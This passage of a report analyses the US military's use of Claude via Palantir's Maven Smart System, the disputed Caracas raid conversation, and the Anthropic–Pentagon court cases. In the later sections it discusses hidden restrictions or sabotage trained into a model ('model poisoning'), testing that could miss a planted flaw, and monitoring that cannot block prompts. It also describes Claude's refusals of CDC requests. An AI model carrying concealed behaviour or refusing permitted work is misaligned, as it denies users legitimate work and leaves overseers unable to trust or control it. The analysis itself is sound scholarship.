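
Palantir probably has the widest view of such a chain. It maintains the platform and learns about its use from engineers in the field as well as from logs. Probasco interviewed Palantir engineers who had worked beside soldiers at Fort Liberty in North Carolina and on several deployments abroad. At exercises, she also watched field engineers teach people to use the system and collect their complaints. An engineer working beside users can see both a setting and its effect on an analyst's work. How much the company can see from its own offices depends on clearances and on what each command allows.

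### Tools that end users build

The table's third row allows for an assistant written by someone in the military. US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo around the world, has given the most detailed account of this. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said in an interview for *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) that technical staff had made roughly 33 applications in the first two weeks of the Iran war.

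The builders came from the command's own analysis centre. They had worked in another building and received requests by email. When the war began, Transcom's leaders moved them onto the operations floor, where they could see the same screens as the operators. Operators brought them problems, and Samuelson wanted a first working version within 24 hours, which the team would improve as people used it. The team connected and deployed everything in MSS.

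One tool collected State Department cables and summarised those that might affect Transcom's work, such as cables about a country's refusal to let aircraft fly over it. The command's political adviser would otherwise have had to search hundreds of pages. Another tool used MSS data on flights and cargo to summarise the past 24 hours for the commander, General Randall Reed, including how many movements were late. Samuelson said the tool took about 15 seconds to produce a summary that had previously required four to five "people hours".

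Samuelson said about half of the 33 tools are still in use, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of part of the interview. Other tools predicted demand for munitions or filled gaps in fuel and maintenance data. He said many details remained classified. The Vanguard USA could find no independent confirmation of the number of applications, and the original article reported none for the time savings. All these figures come from one official describing his own command's work. In the published accounts of these tools, Samuelson did not credit a particular language model. Those that summarised text probably used Claude, since Anthropic was then the supplier for MSS.

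These were logistics tools, and a wrong count of late flights matters less than a wrong target. But the same platform serves both purposes, and the method spreads easily. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley, speaking of Maven in general, said operational staff take the process they receive and "reconstruct it" to improve it. This arrangement has an advantage over a distant supplier because the builder can learn within minutes that a summary has left out something important.

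It also makes the system harder to describe afterwards. In the Army exercises that Probasco studied, developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, and a separate contractor tested the results continuously. Transcom's team aimed for a first version in a day. A builder working that fast has to make many small choices, such as whether an aircraft that lands ten minutes after its planned time counts as late, and the general who reads the total may never learn about them.

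Probably nobody could have fully described how MSS was configured on any one day of the war. Transcom's builders knew their own tools. Palantir could perhaps have listed every function running on its platform, but the list would not have explained why a builder included one data source and left out another. Anthropic knew the model but not the applications, unless someone told it about them. To examine a tool that had fallen out of use, an investigator would need a saved copy of its prompts and settings, but staff with a 24-hour deadline have little time to document a prototype.

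Changes in the tools add to the difficulty. Transcom's team used AI Hivemind, a Palantir product that coordinates and retrains AI agents, so an agent that answered a question in March may have behaved differently by April. Some of Transcom's data also appeared on the dashboard of Centcom's commander through live links, which replaced slides and emails. Live figures are more useful in a war, but unlike slides, they preserve what a commander saw only if the platform stores its earlier states.

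Reed, who received the 15-second summaries, has warned about relying on such systems. In DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), he describes how an enemy might manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". A commander with only the summary would have trouble distinguishing this deliberate interference from an ordinary mistake in a prompt.

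### More users and a permanent programme

MSS had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, after the war had increased demand. The number doubled roughly every seven months, close to Palantir's claim of every six. Mazol said the Pentagon was extending MSS to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the system's uses now include supply chains, readiness and budget data. So many of the new users probably have nothing to do with targeting, but each command that joins can still bring its own data and, if it follows Transcom's example, its own tools.

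Responsibility for the system inside the Pentagon was split for several years. From 2022 the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licences and managed the text functions, while NGA handled imagery and produced the computer-vision models. In the reconstructed request, the detector that marked the vehicles and the assistant that described them would have come under different agencies. Probasco noted in 2024 that companies working on MSS had no single point of contact and no experienced programme office.

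On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with lasting funding in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. His memo gave the department 30 days to move oversight from NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office and assigned future contracting with Palantir to the Army. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $2.3 billion for MSS and a related system for managing strikes.

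A permanent programme should make it clearer which officials have to understand MSS as a whole. Responsibility is still partly divided, because the office that oversees the system does not write the contract. If that office wanted Palantir to keep complete records of every prompt, it might need the Army to add the requirement to the contract. Feinberg issued the memo while the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude, so the memo committed the military to Palantir's platform for the long term but not to any particular language model.

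Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. This is consistent with the demonstrations, in which a user chooses the target and weapon and gives the order. Defense One reports that Pentagon policy also requires people to select targets. The company's statement covers the formal decision, but the person making it works from candidates, rankings and summaries that software helped prepare. In the road-repair crew example, a person would have approved the strike, but the mistake would have come from a search limit that neither the analyst nor the commander had set.

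## The January 2026 Caracas raid and a disputed conversation between Anthropic and Palantir

Two months before the war with Iran, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a question that an Anthropic executive allegedly asked about a US raid in Venezuela. On January 3, 2026, US special operations forces raided Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. The Pentagon says the executive later raised the operation with Palantir, which reported the conversation to the Pentagon. Anthropic says that account is false.

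### What the reports say about Claude's part

On February 13, about six weeks after the raid, the Wall Street Journal cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its story in The Straits Times, *US used Anthropic's AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*. Two sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the active operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, whether its use was connected to Palantir, or whether other companies' models were also used.

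Albergotti (2026) adds in the Semafor article *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. They might have been using it to summarise incoming reports, or might have had it open and hardly used it. Albergotti thinks Claude played "no meaningful role", because the technology is not yet good enough. People at Palantir told him that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of a customised application. That figure is a share of the software and does not show how much the model influences decisions, since even a one-line summary can change an officer's mind.

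Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) goes much further. Its summary of the Wall Street Journal report describes AI-enabled targeting that reportedly helped bomb several sites in Caracas. The AI could be Claude or the computer-vision detectors that the military has used for years. The Guardian, as extracted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*, said it was unclear how the military had deployed Claude. The extract also gives the Venezuelan defence ministry's count of 83 people killed in the raid.

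Later court documents do not show what Claude did in the raid. Martinez (2026), in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro*, reports on a September ruling that mentions a "sensitive overseas military operation" without naming it. Martinez acknowledges that Claude's function remains undisclosed, so the article's text does not support its headline.

Anthropic said it could not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation. It may have known little more than the newspapers did. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* raises the possibility that Claude was identifying persons of interest inside Palantir's systems while nobody at Anthropic could tell where analysis became targeting. Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told the magazine that an operation has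 the supervision his group wants if people decide which targets to bomb, but that how thoroughly they check the list is a separate question.

Several news reports suggested that the raid broke Anthropic's published usage policy, which forbids using Claude to support violence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a looser policy for the Pentagon, accepted by the companies whose platforms carried Claude to the military. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. No report of the raid describes either of these prohibited uses. A Pentagon memo quoted in the order calls the use that Anthropic had questioned "clearly permitted" under its terms with the contractor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario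 Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to it. The two sides therefore agree that the military was allowed to use Claude as it did, but they disagree about the conversation.

### Several versions of one conversation

Albergotti gives the fullest account. An Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive soon after the raid, at one of the companies' regular check-ins. The executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved of the use of its technology for that purpose, was alarmed that it might resist such use in future, and told the Pentagon. Albergotti's source for the executive's report to the Pentagon is a senior Defense Department official, so readers have a Pentagon official's description of how the executive understood the Anthropic official.

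Other accounts differ on what the Anthropic official said. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had "asked whether" the military used its software in the raid. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) reports that Anthropic contacted Palantir "to raise concerns", and credits this version to Axios. The differences matter because an engineer might ask how a model was used in order to improve it, whereas raising concerns is already an objection.

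Anthropic's denials also vary. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had not made "any such call to the Department of War", but Albergotti described a conversation with Palantir. Anthropic told Albergotti that his account was false and that it had not discussed the matter with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The Fortune article *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products* (Mathews, 2026) quotes a similar denial that mentions Palantir by name.

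Because of the exception for technical matters, both sides could be truthfully describing the same meeting. This is speculation, but an Anthropic employee could have asked whether Claude had been slow or had refused requests that weekend, and considered the question routine. A Palantir executive who knew about the raid could have taken the question as a complaint about it.

Palantir is best placed to settle the matter, but its chief executive, Alex Karp, has declined to. He told Mathews that he had been in numerous discussions with everyone involved but would not give specifics because he did not want to "out conversations".

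The court record doesn't settle the dispute either. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in a declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a vendor of operational support software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, law or morality, or something else. Michael also did not point to any step Anthropic took to stop Claude's use. The court's order names neither Palantir nor Caracas. The link to them comes from press reports and from Michael's public statements in March. According to Mathews, Michael alleged in those statements that Palantir had told the Pentagon of Anthropic's inquiry about the Maduro mission.

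### How the Pentagon responded

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told Albergotti that the department was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic and that partners must "be willing to help our warfighters win in any fight". The official who spoke to Axios said the department needed to re-evaluate any company that would jeopardise the success of forces in the field. Officials also began calling Anthropic a possible "supply chain risk", a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier's products. The Pentagon made that finding in March, and federal courts have since disagreed about whether it acted lawfully, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

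Several people briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the conversation led to the rupture, but the dates suggest that it worsened an existing quarrel. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic since the autumn of 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, with no limits set by the company. On January 9, six days after the raid, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. This department-wide policy was probably in preparation before anyone at Anthropic could have asked about Caracas.

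In his March 2 memo justifying the formal finding, Michael lists the conversation last among his reasons. He writes that Anthropic's leadership questioned the use of its technology "during a time of active military operations". Albergotti puts the conversation after the raid. Both accounts could be literally true, since the US military usually has some operation under way, but the memo's wording can easily give the impression that Anthropic interrupted a mission.

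The September appeals court opinion used even stronger language. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes a passage saying that the episode alarmed the department and its prime contractor, and raised doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working". Michael's memo uses almost the same words, so the passage probably repeats the department's own account and adds little independent evidence about what Palantir's executive thought.

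### Palantir as the channel

Anthropic was in direct contact with the Pentagon, but the emails Amodei and Michael exchanged from December 2025 to March 2026 dealt with contract terms. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it depended largely on Palantir to learn what Claude had done on a particular day. Karp told Mathews, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs."

Palantir could tell the Pentagon what Anthropic had said at a check-in, but secrecy rules would have limited what it could tell Anthropic about the raid, even if the executive had wanted to answer. The Pentagon could therefore learn of Anthropic's question, along with Palantir's interpretation of it, while Anthropic still had no answer.

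Palantir also had its own reasons to take the question seriously. The Pentagon was a very large customer, and Albergotti reports that military planners worried that they would rely on a company like Palantir and then find during an operation that a supplier's rules prevented them from using its product. If Palantir had heard a hint of such a problem and kept quiet, the Pentagon would have blamed it later.

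The contracts may have made Palantir react more strongly. Companies that supplied Claude to the military had to agree to Anthropic's usage policy. If Anthropic had decided that the raid broke the policy, it would presumably have complained first to Palantir, so even a neutral question about the raid could have sounded like the start of a contract dispute. The two companies also differ on limiting how customers use their technology. Albergotti writes that Palantir, on principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology, and Karp told Mathews that the department should have "wide license". An executive used to that approach might find any question about a particular operation strange.

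None of this proves that the executive exaggerated. Palantir stood to lose from a break with Anthropic, because Claude was then the only model of its kind on classified networks and replacing it would take work. Still, Palantir's interests explain why the Pentagon needed to ask Anthropic directly what the official had meant. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use before the department acted against the company. The department went ahead anyway, and Michael's memo still cited the question.

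### Whether a supplier should be able to ask

A developer needs to know how its product performs to improve it, and on classified networks it learns little unless it asks. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that the limits he proposed came from knowledge of how these models behave and where they fail. That knowledge would be hard to keep up to date without reports of failures in military use. Asking is also one of the few ways to find out whether a customer is following a usage policy, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this one. A source told Axios that the company was confident the military had always complied. Without access to prompts, the company could have based that confidence only on what its partners and customers told it.

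Albergotti compares Anthropic unfavourably with the maker of a fighter jet, which might warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G force but would not demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison is a good argument against demanding guarantees but a weaker one against asking questions, because a manufacturer that never learned how its planes had performed would eventually give pilots the wrong limit.

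The military's case rests partly on secrecy. If a supplier asks whether forces used its software in a particular raid, a truthful answer reveals something about a classified operation, and a refusal may do so too. The military also needs to know before an operation starts that its tools will work throughout. Albergotti mentions reports that Elon Musk cut off his Starlink satellite service during a Ukrainian operation because he feared escalation. Finally, elected leaders and their appointees are supposed to control the armed forces. After an early court ruling, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department argued that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

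Officials also had a reason to interpret a question from Anthropic as a claim to control. Michael says that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the company's two restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. But if Michael remembers the meeting correctly, Pentagon officials had spent a month thinking that a commander might have to call Anthropic for permission when Palantir told them the company was asking about Caracas.

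Even so, asking about a completed raid does not show that a developer could stop one. Starlink's owner operates the service and can switch it off, but the court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military had deployed it. Anthropic still had power through its contracts and future versions of the model, though the Pentagon could have limited its power under the contracts by negotiating a promise of continued service.

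How reasonable the question was depends on which version is true. An engineer would learn little from being told whether forces used Claude in the Maduro raid, and would need to know what went wrong, on what kind of task and with which version of the model. The answer would mainly help someone who was checking compliance or worried about the company's reputation. If the Anthropic official asked only whether Claude was used, the Pentagon had some grounds for unease. Albergotti sympathises with the Pentagon's position but still calls its threats against Anthropic out of proportion.

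A developer can often learn about a model's faults without learning about the operation in which it was used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the court, Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. The CDC's work is less secret than a raid, but a similar report from a classified network could give the type of task, the model version and the number of refusals without a place or date. A military officer could check it before it left the network. Such a report would help Anthropic fix the model's faults, but Anthropic could not learn from it whether anyone had used Claude in Caracas. The company would still have to rely on others' word about whether they had followed its usage policy.

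## What the Anthropic court cases showed about each party's view

Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon went to federal courts in California and Washington. To argue about whether Anthropic could interfere with military systems, lawyers for both sides had to explain who could access a deployed copy of Claude, who tested it and who could read what people typed into it. The two sides barely disputed those facts, but the courts reached opposite results.

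### The contract dispute and the designations

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, a platform on which the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit said that lethal autonomous warfare could mean Claude identifying a military target by itself, deciding that the conditions for attack were met and launching the weapon.

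Anthropic based both bans largely on what it knew about the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. The company also feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It thought, too, that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, but that is a view about policy and does not depend on special knowledge of Claude.

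Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon's reply at a meeting on February 24, 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he could use to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

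Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with the company. The formal documents followed on March 3 under two laws. Section 3252, a military procurement provision that Congress drafted in 2010, covers national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers information technology that agencies buy. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

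### What remained of Claude's safeguards on classified networks

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Second, separate software monitors for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Third, customers agree to a usage policy. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described what remained of these layers on Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon had used since March 2025.

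The trained layer is part of the model's weights, so every copy of the model includes it. The D.C. Circuit says Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of general principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Lin does not explain how Claude Gov's training differed from the commercial model's.

Only a limited monitor remained of the second layer. It scores prompts for risk and records the scores, but it cannot block a prompt or change how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and Lin does not say who can. The scores presumably stayed on the same networks as the prompts, where the Pentagon or its contractors could read them. The third layer, the usage policy, was purely contractual, so Anthropic could not enforce it technically.

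Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. A deployed copy of Claude does not change through use, and Anthropic cannot patch it, so it has to train a new model to replace it. Before anyone could use the new model in operations, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers ran their own security tests and evaluations. They gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise this work, but it answered questions and requests that came out of it. Elsewhere in her order, Lin says the Pentagon and its prime contractors did the testing, so it is unclear who did which part.

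Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over restrictions, its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The company offered this as evidence of a good relationship. It also suggests that little information about Claude's faults reached Anthropic, because a language model in daily use for a year must have given some bad answers. Either users did not report them, or the reports got no further than Palantir or a military office.

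Most of these details come from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work. Anthropic had an interest in appearing unable to interfere, but Pentagon staff worked with these systems and could have contradicted him if Anthropic had kept a connection to the systems. The government offered no evidence against his account, and it relied on his description of the testing in its argument. The declaration is therefore good evidence that Anthropic had no remote access, but weaker evidence that the tests were thorough, since neither side gave the court the test results.

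### The refusals at the CDC

Government lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the CDC in 2025. Lin attributes the refusals to the agency's use of a general commercial model instead of Claude Gov, but she doesn't say what the prompts were about. Anthropic blocks help with making biological weapons, and a disease agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, so the prompts may have resembled requests that Anthropic wants Claude to refuse when they come from the public.

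A CDC scientist would have seen only that Claude refused the request. The refusal might have looked the same whether it came from the model's training or from the separate monitoring software, and the court record does not establish which it was. If the model had learned in training to refuse such requests, the tendency was in its weights, and a government version trained in a similar way might have shared it. If the monitoring software had stopped the request, the same model could have answered once someone changed the settings around it.

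In either case, the refusals resulted from a choice about deployment. The agency had a product with protections meant for ordinary customers, and those protections worked roughly as Anthropic had designed them to. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic dealt with them. The fix was not immediate, however. An email in the record describes the problem as "almost resolved", and its thread did not begin until December 4, 2025.

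The government treated the episode as one reason for losing trust in Anthropic. The episode is weak evidence that the company would obstruct the military, because Anthropic helped to remove the obstacle. It better supports a narrower concern about testing, since apparently nobody had checked beforehand whether this version of Claude suited the agency's work, and staff discovered its limits only while using it. A public health office can usually wait while a supplier and its partners fix such a problem, but a headquarters in the middle of an operation often can't.

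### The "kill switch" claim

The Pentagon gave its reasons for the section 3252 designation in a four-page document. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic, completed it on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. His main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

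In a declaration on March 17, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed another declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risks of model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". Lin took this as a concession that the original fear had no basis.

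The Pentagon had misunderstood what its supplier could do. Unlike Microsoft in the Israeli case, Anthropic ran none of the computers its military customer was using. Michael could have learned this from the cloud providers, Palantir or Anthropic, which he was emailing at the time. Lin thought Anthropic "could have readily dispelled" the mistake if the Pentagon had raised the concern with it before acting.

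### The argument about hidden restrictions

The government's remaining argument after March was stronger because it did not require Anthropic to have any connection to the deployed model. Anthropic decides how Claude behaves through training, and nobody can tell everything the model will refuse by inspecting its weights. Because the company had publicly declared certain uses unacceptable, it could train its next model to refuse them or do them badly, and deliver it without telling anyone. The government's lawyers called this "model poisoning". They said the concern would remain whatever rights the contract gave the department, since the department could not tell what was in the weights from a promise to allow every lawful use.

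Testing cannot completely rule out a hidden restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails at random on one request in 50,000. Testers who give it 10,000 requests of the same general kind have only about an 18 percent chance of seeing a failure. A developer who wanted to hide a restriction could instead tie it to a combination of circumstances that no tester was likely to think of, and it might first appear during a battle.

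The government's second argument was about the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto". A commander planning something close to one of the two bans would have to work out whether the ban applied, and might worry about what Anthropic would do if it disagreed. The disputed conversation about the Caracas raid had strengthened this worry inside the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

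This second argument does not depend on sabotage. A military that wants no supplier's opinion on lawful operations can reasonably refuse to buy from a company that insists on giving one. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But this argument did not by itself justify labeling the company a threat to national security. The government needed the argument about hidden restrictions to do that.

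Lin rejected that argument mainly for lack of evidence. The Pentagon tested each model on the kinds of task it planned to use the model for, and it offered nothing to show that these tests would miss a planted flaw. It had begun auditing the Claude software it already had, and did not claim to have found any wrongdoing. It also controlled when a new model would replace the old one, so it could keep a version it trusted while it examined the next. None of this proves that the tests would catch a well-hidden restriction, but Lin was deciding whether the government had supported its claim, and a four-page memo with no technical analysis provided little support.

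The argument also applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, since any company can train hidden behaviour into its product, including one that has signed an "any lawful use" clause. The only remaining difference was that the government trusted Anthropic less. I think the company's openness was a stronger reason to trust it than the government allowed.

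Anthropic had named the two uses it objected to, so testers knew which uses to check for sabotage. An open objection gives a supplier a motive for sabotage that its competitors may lack, but a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and say nothing.

An accidental restriction is probably more likely than a deliberate one. Training a model to refuse one kind of request can also make it refuse similar ones, without anyone at the developer intending or noticing it. A military user would find these refusals as inconvenient as sabotage, and removing the two bans from the contract would not prevent them.

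### Neither side could check the other

Suppose Claude Gov refuses to summarise intercepted messages for an analyst. The Pentagon and its contractors can read the prompt, if the system logged it, and perhaps the monitor's risk score. They can vary the request slightly until they find the words that set off the refusal. But they do not have the training examples and earlier versions of the model that might show where the behaviour came from. Anthropic has those, but it cannot see the prompt or know that a refusal took place.

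Secrecy rules make this harder but not impossible. According to Lin, the government granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, allowing the company to support classified projects. Some of its staff could presumably have examined a secret prompt if someone had brought it to them. But the clearance did not entitle Anthropic to look at prompts on its own initiative, so the company still depended on a customer or contractor to notice a problem and decide to share it.

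Compliance with the two bans was equally hard to check. Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was using Claude for mass surveillance. Inspecting Claude would not show the Pentagon whether Anthropic had trained it to resist some lawful task. Michael asked Anthropic in an email to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". A few months later, the government's lawyers defended the designation by saying the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

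The monitor's scores might have helped a little. A monthly count of high-risk prompts, without their text, would have given Anthropic some information about how the military used Claude while revealing little about any operation. The count could not have settled the question of surveillance, because a prompt to summarise one person's phone records looks much the same whether the user has one person's records or a million people's. Lin's order contains no sign that either side used the scores. Palantir, which could see prompts and settings that Anthropic could not, was not a party to either case.

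### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. A D.C. Circuit panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest term for what they might do | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
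| Anthropic's restrictions | An open position on contract terms, not covert sabotage | Training that limits what Claude does, whatever the motive |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the designation | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The government acted on the refusal of a contract term |

Both definitions also mention sabotage and "maliciously" introducing unwanted functions. Anthropic argued that these words showed the kind of conduct Congress meant, so "manipulate" should also require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, and that the law is concerned with what a supplier does to a product's function. The majority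 read the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's request for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that definition, a company that trains its model to refuse a task has manipulated the model, even if the company announced the refusal in advance.

The majority's ruling therefore did not depend on Anthropic having a kill switch. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's article *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim about access after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. According to the evidence before Lin, such an update would be a whole new model, which the Pentagon would have to test and approve.

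Katsas also relied on Claude's refusals. The D.C. Circuit found that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion", though the court did not name an agency in its opening summary. Anthropic later resolved these problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed.

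This can be reconciled with Lin's finding that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, because Lin was describing a model already on the Pentagon's networks, while Katsas was describing what Anthropic could do before delivering one. They differed over how much evidence the government needed. Lin looked for some reason to think that Anthropic had interfered or planned to, and found none. The majority considered the fear of interference reasonable because Anthropic could restrict the model and had said it was willing to hold to its limits.

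Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, quoted by MeriTalk, the majority's interpretation makes a contractor choose between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat. She believed Congress passed the act to guard against dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

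Her objection is hard to answer for general-purpose models, because every developer shapes its model by training and the major ones train theirs to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, nearly any developer could meet this part of the definition. The act also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These requirements protect a supplier only to the extent that judges examine the secretary's reasons. Lin considered a similar requirement in section 3252 and found that Hegseth had merely asserted that no lesser measure would be enough, without any sign that the Pentagon had considered alternatives. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's judgment under FASCSA.

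The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording of the two laws cannot explain. Lin was reviewing a wider set of government actions, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no legal basis. Both men had attacked the company's politics when they announced these measures. Lin also noted that on March 4, just after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos, its newer model. To Lin, this did not seem consistent with a fear of sabotage.

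The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion and had been reluctant from the start to second-guess the military. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's concern about judges managing how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

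Lin thought that notice and a chance to reply would have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access before it acted. The majority, according to Anthropic's petition, considered any procedural failures harmless because an earlier reply would not have changed the secretary's decision. That may well be true of Hegseth, who announced the outcome before his staff wrote down the reasons. But a reply would still have told the officials responsible for these systems how Anthropic's product worked.

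Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider measures but does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The FASCSA designation remains in force, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating it as an active requirement.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The administration opposed the request on November 18. It argued that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

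## Human review at the pace of the Iran campaign

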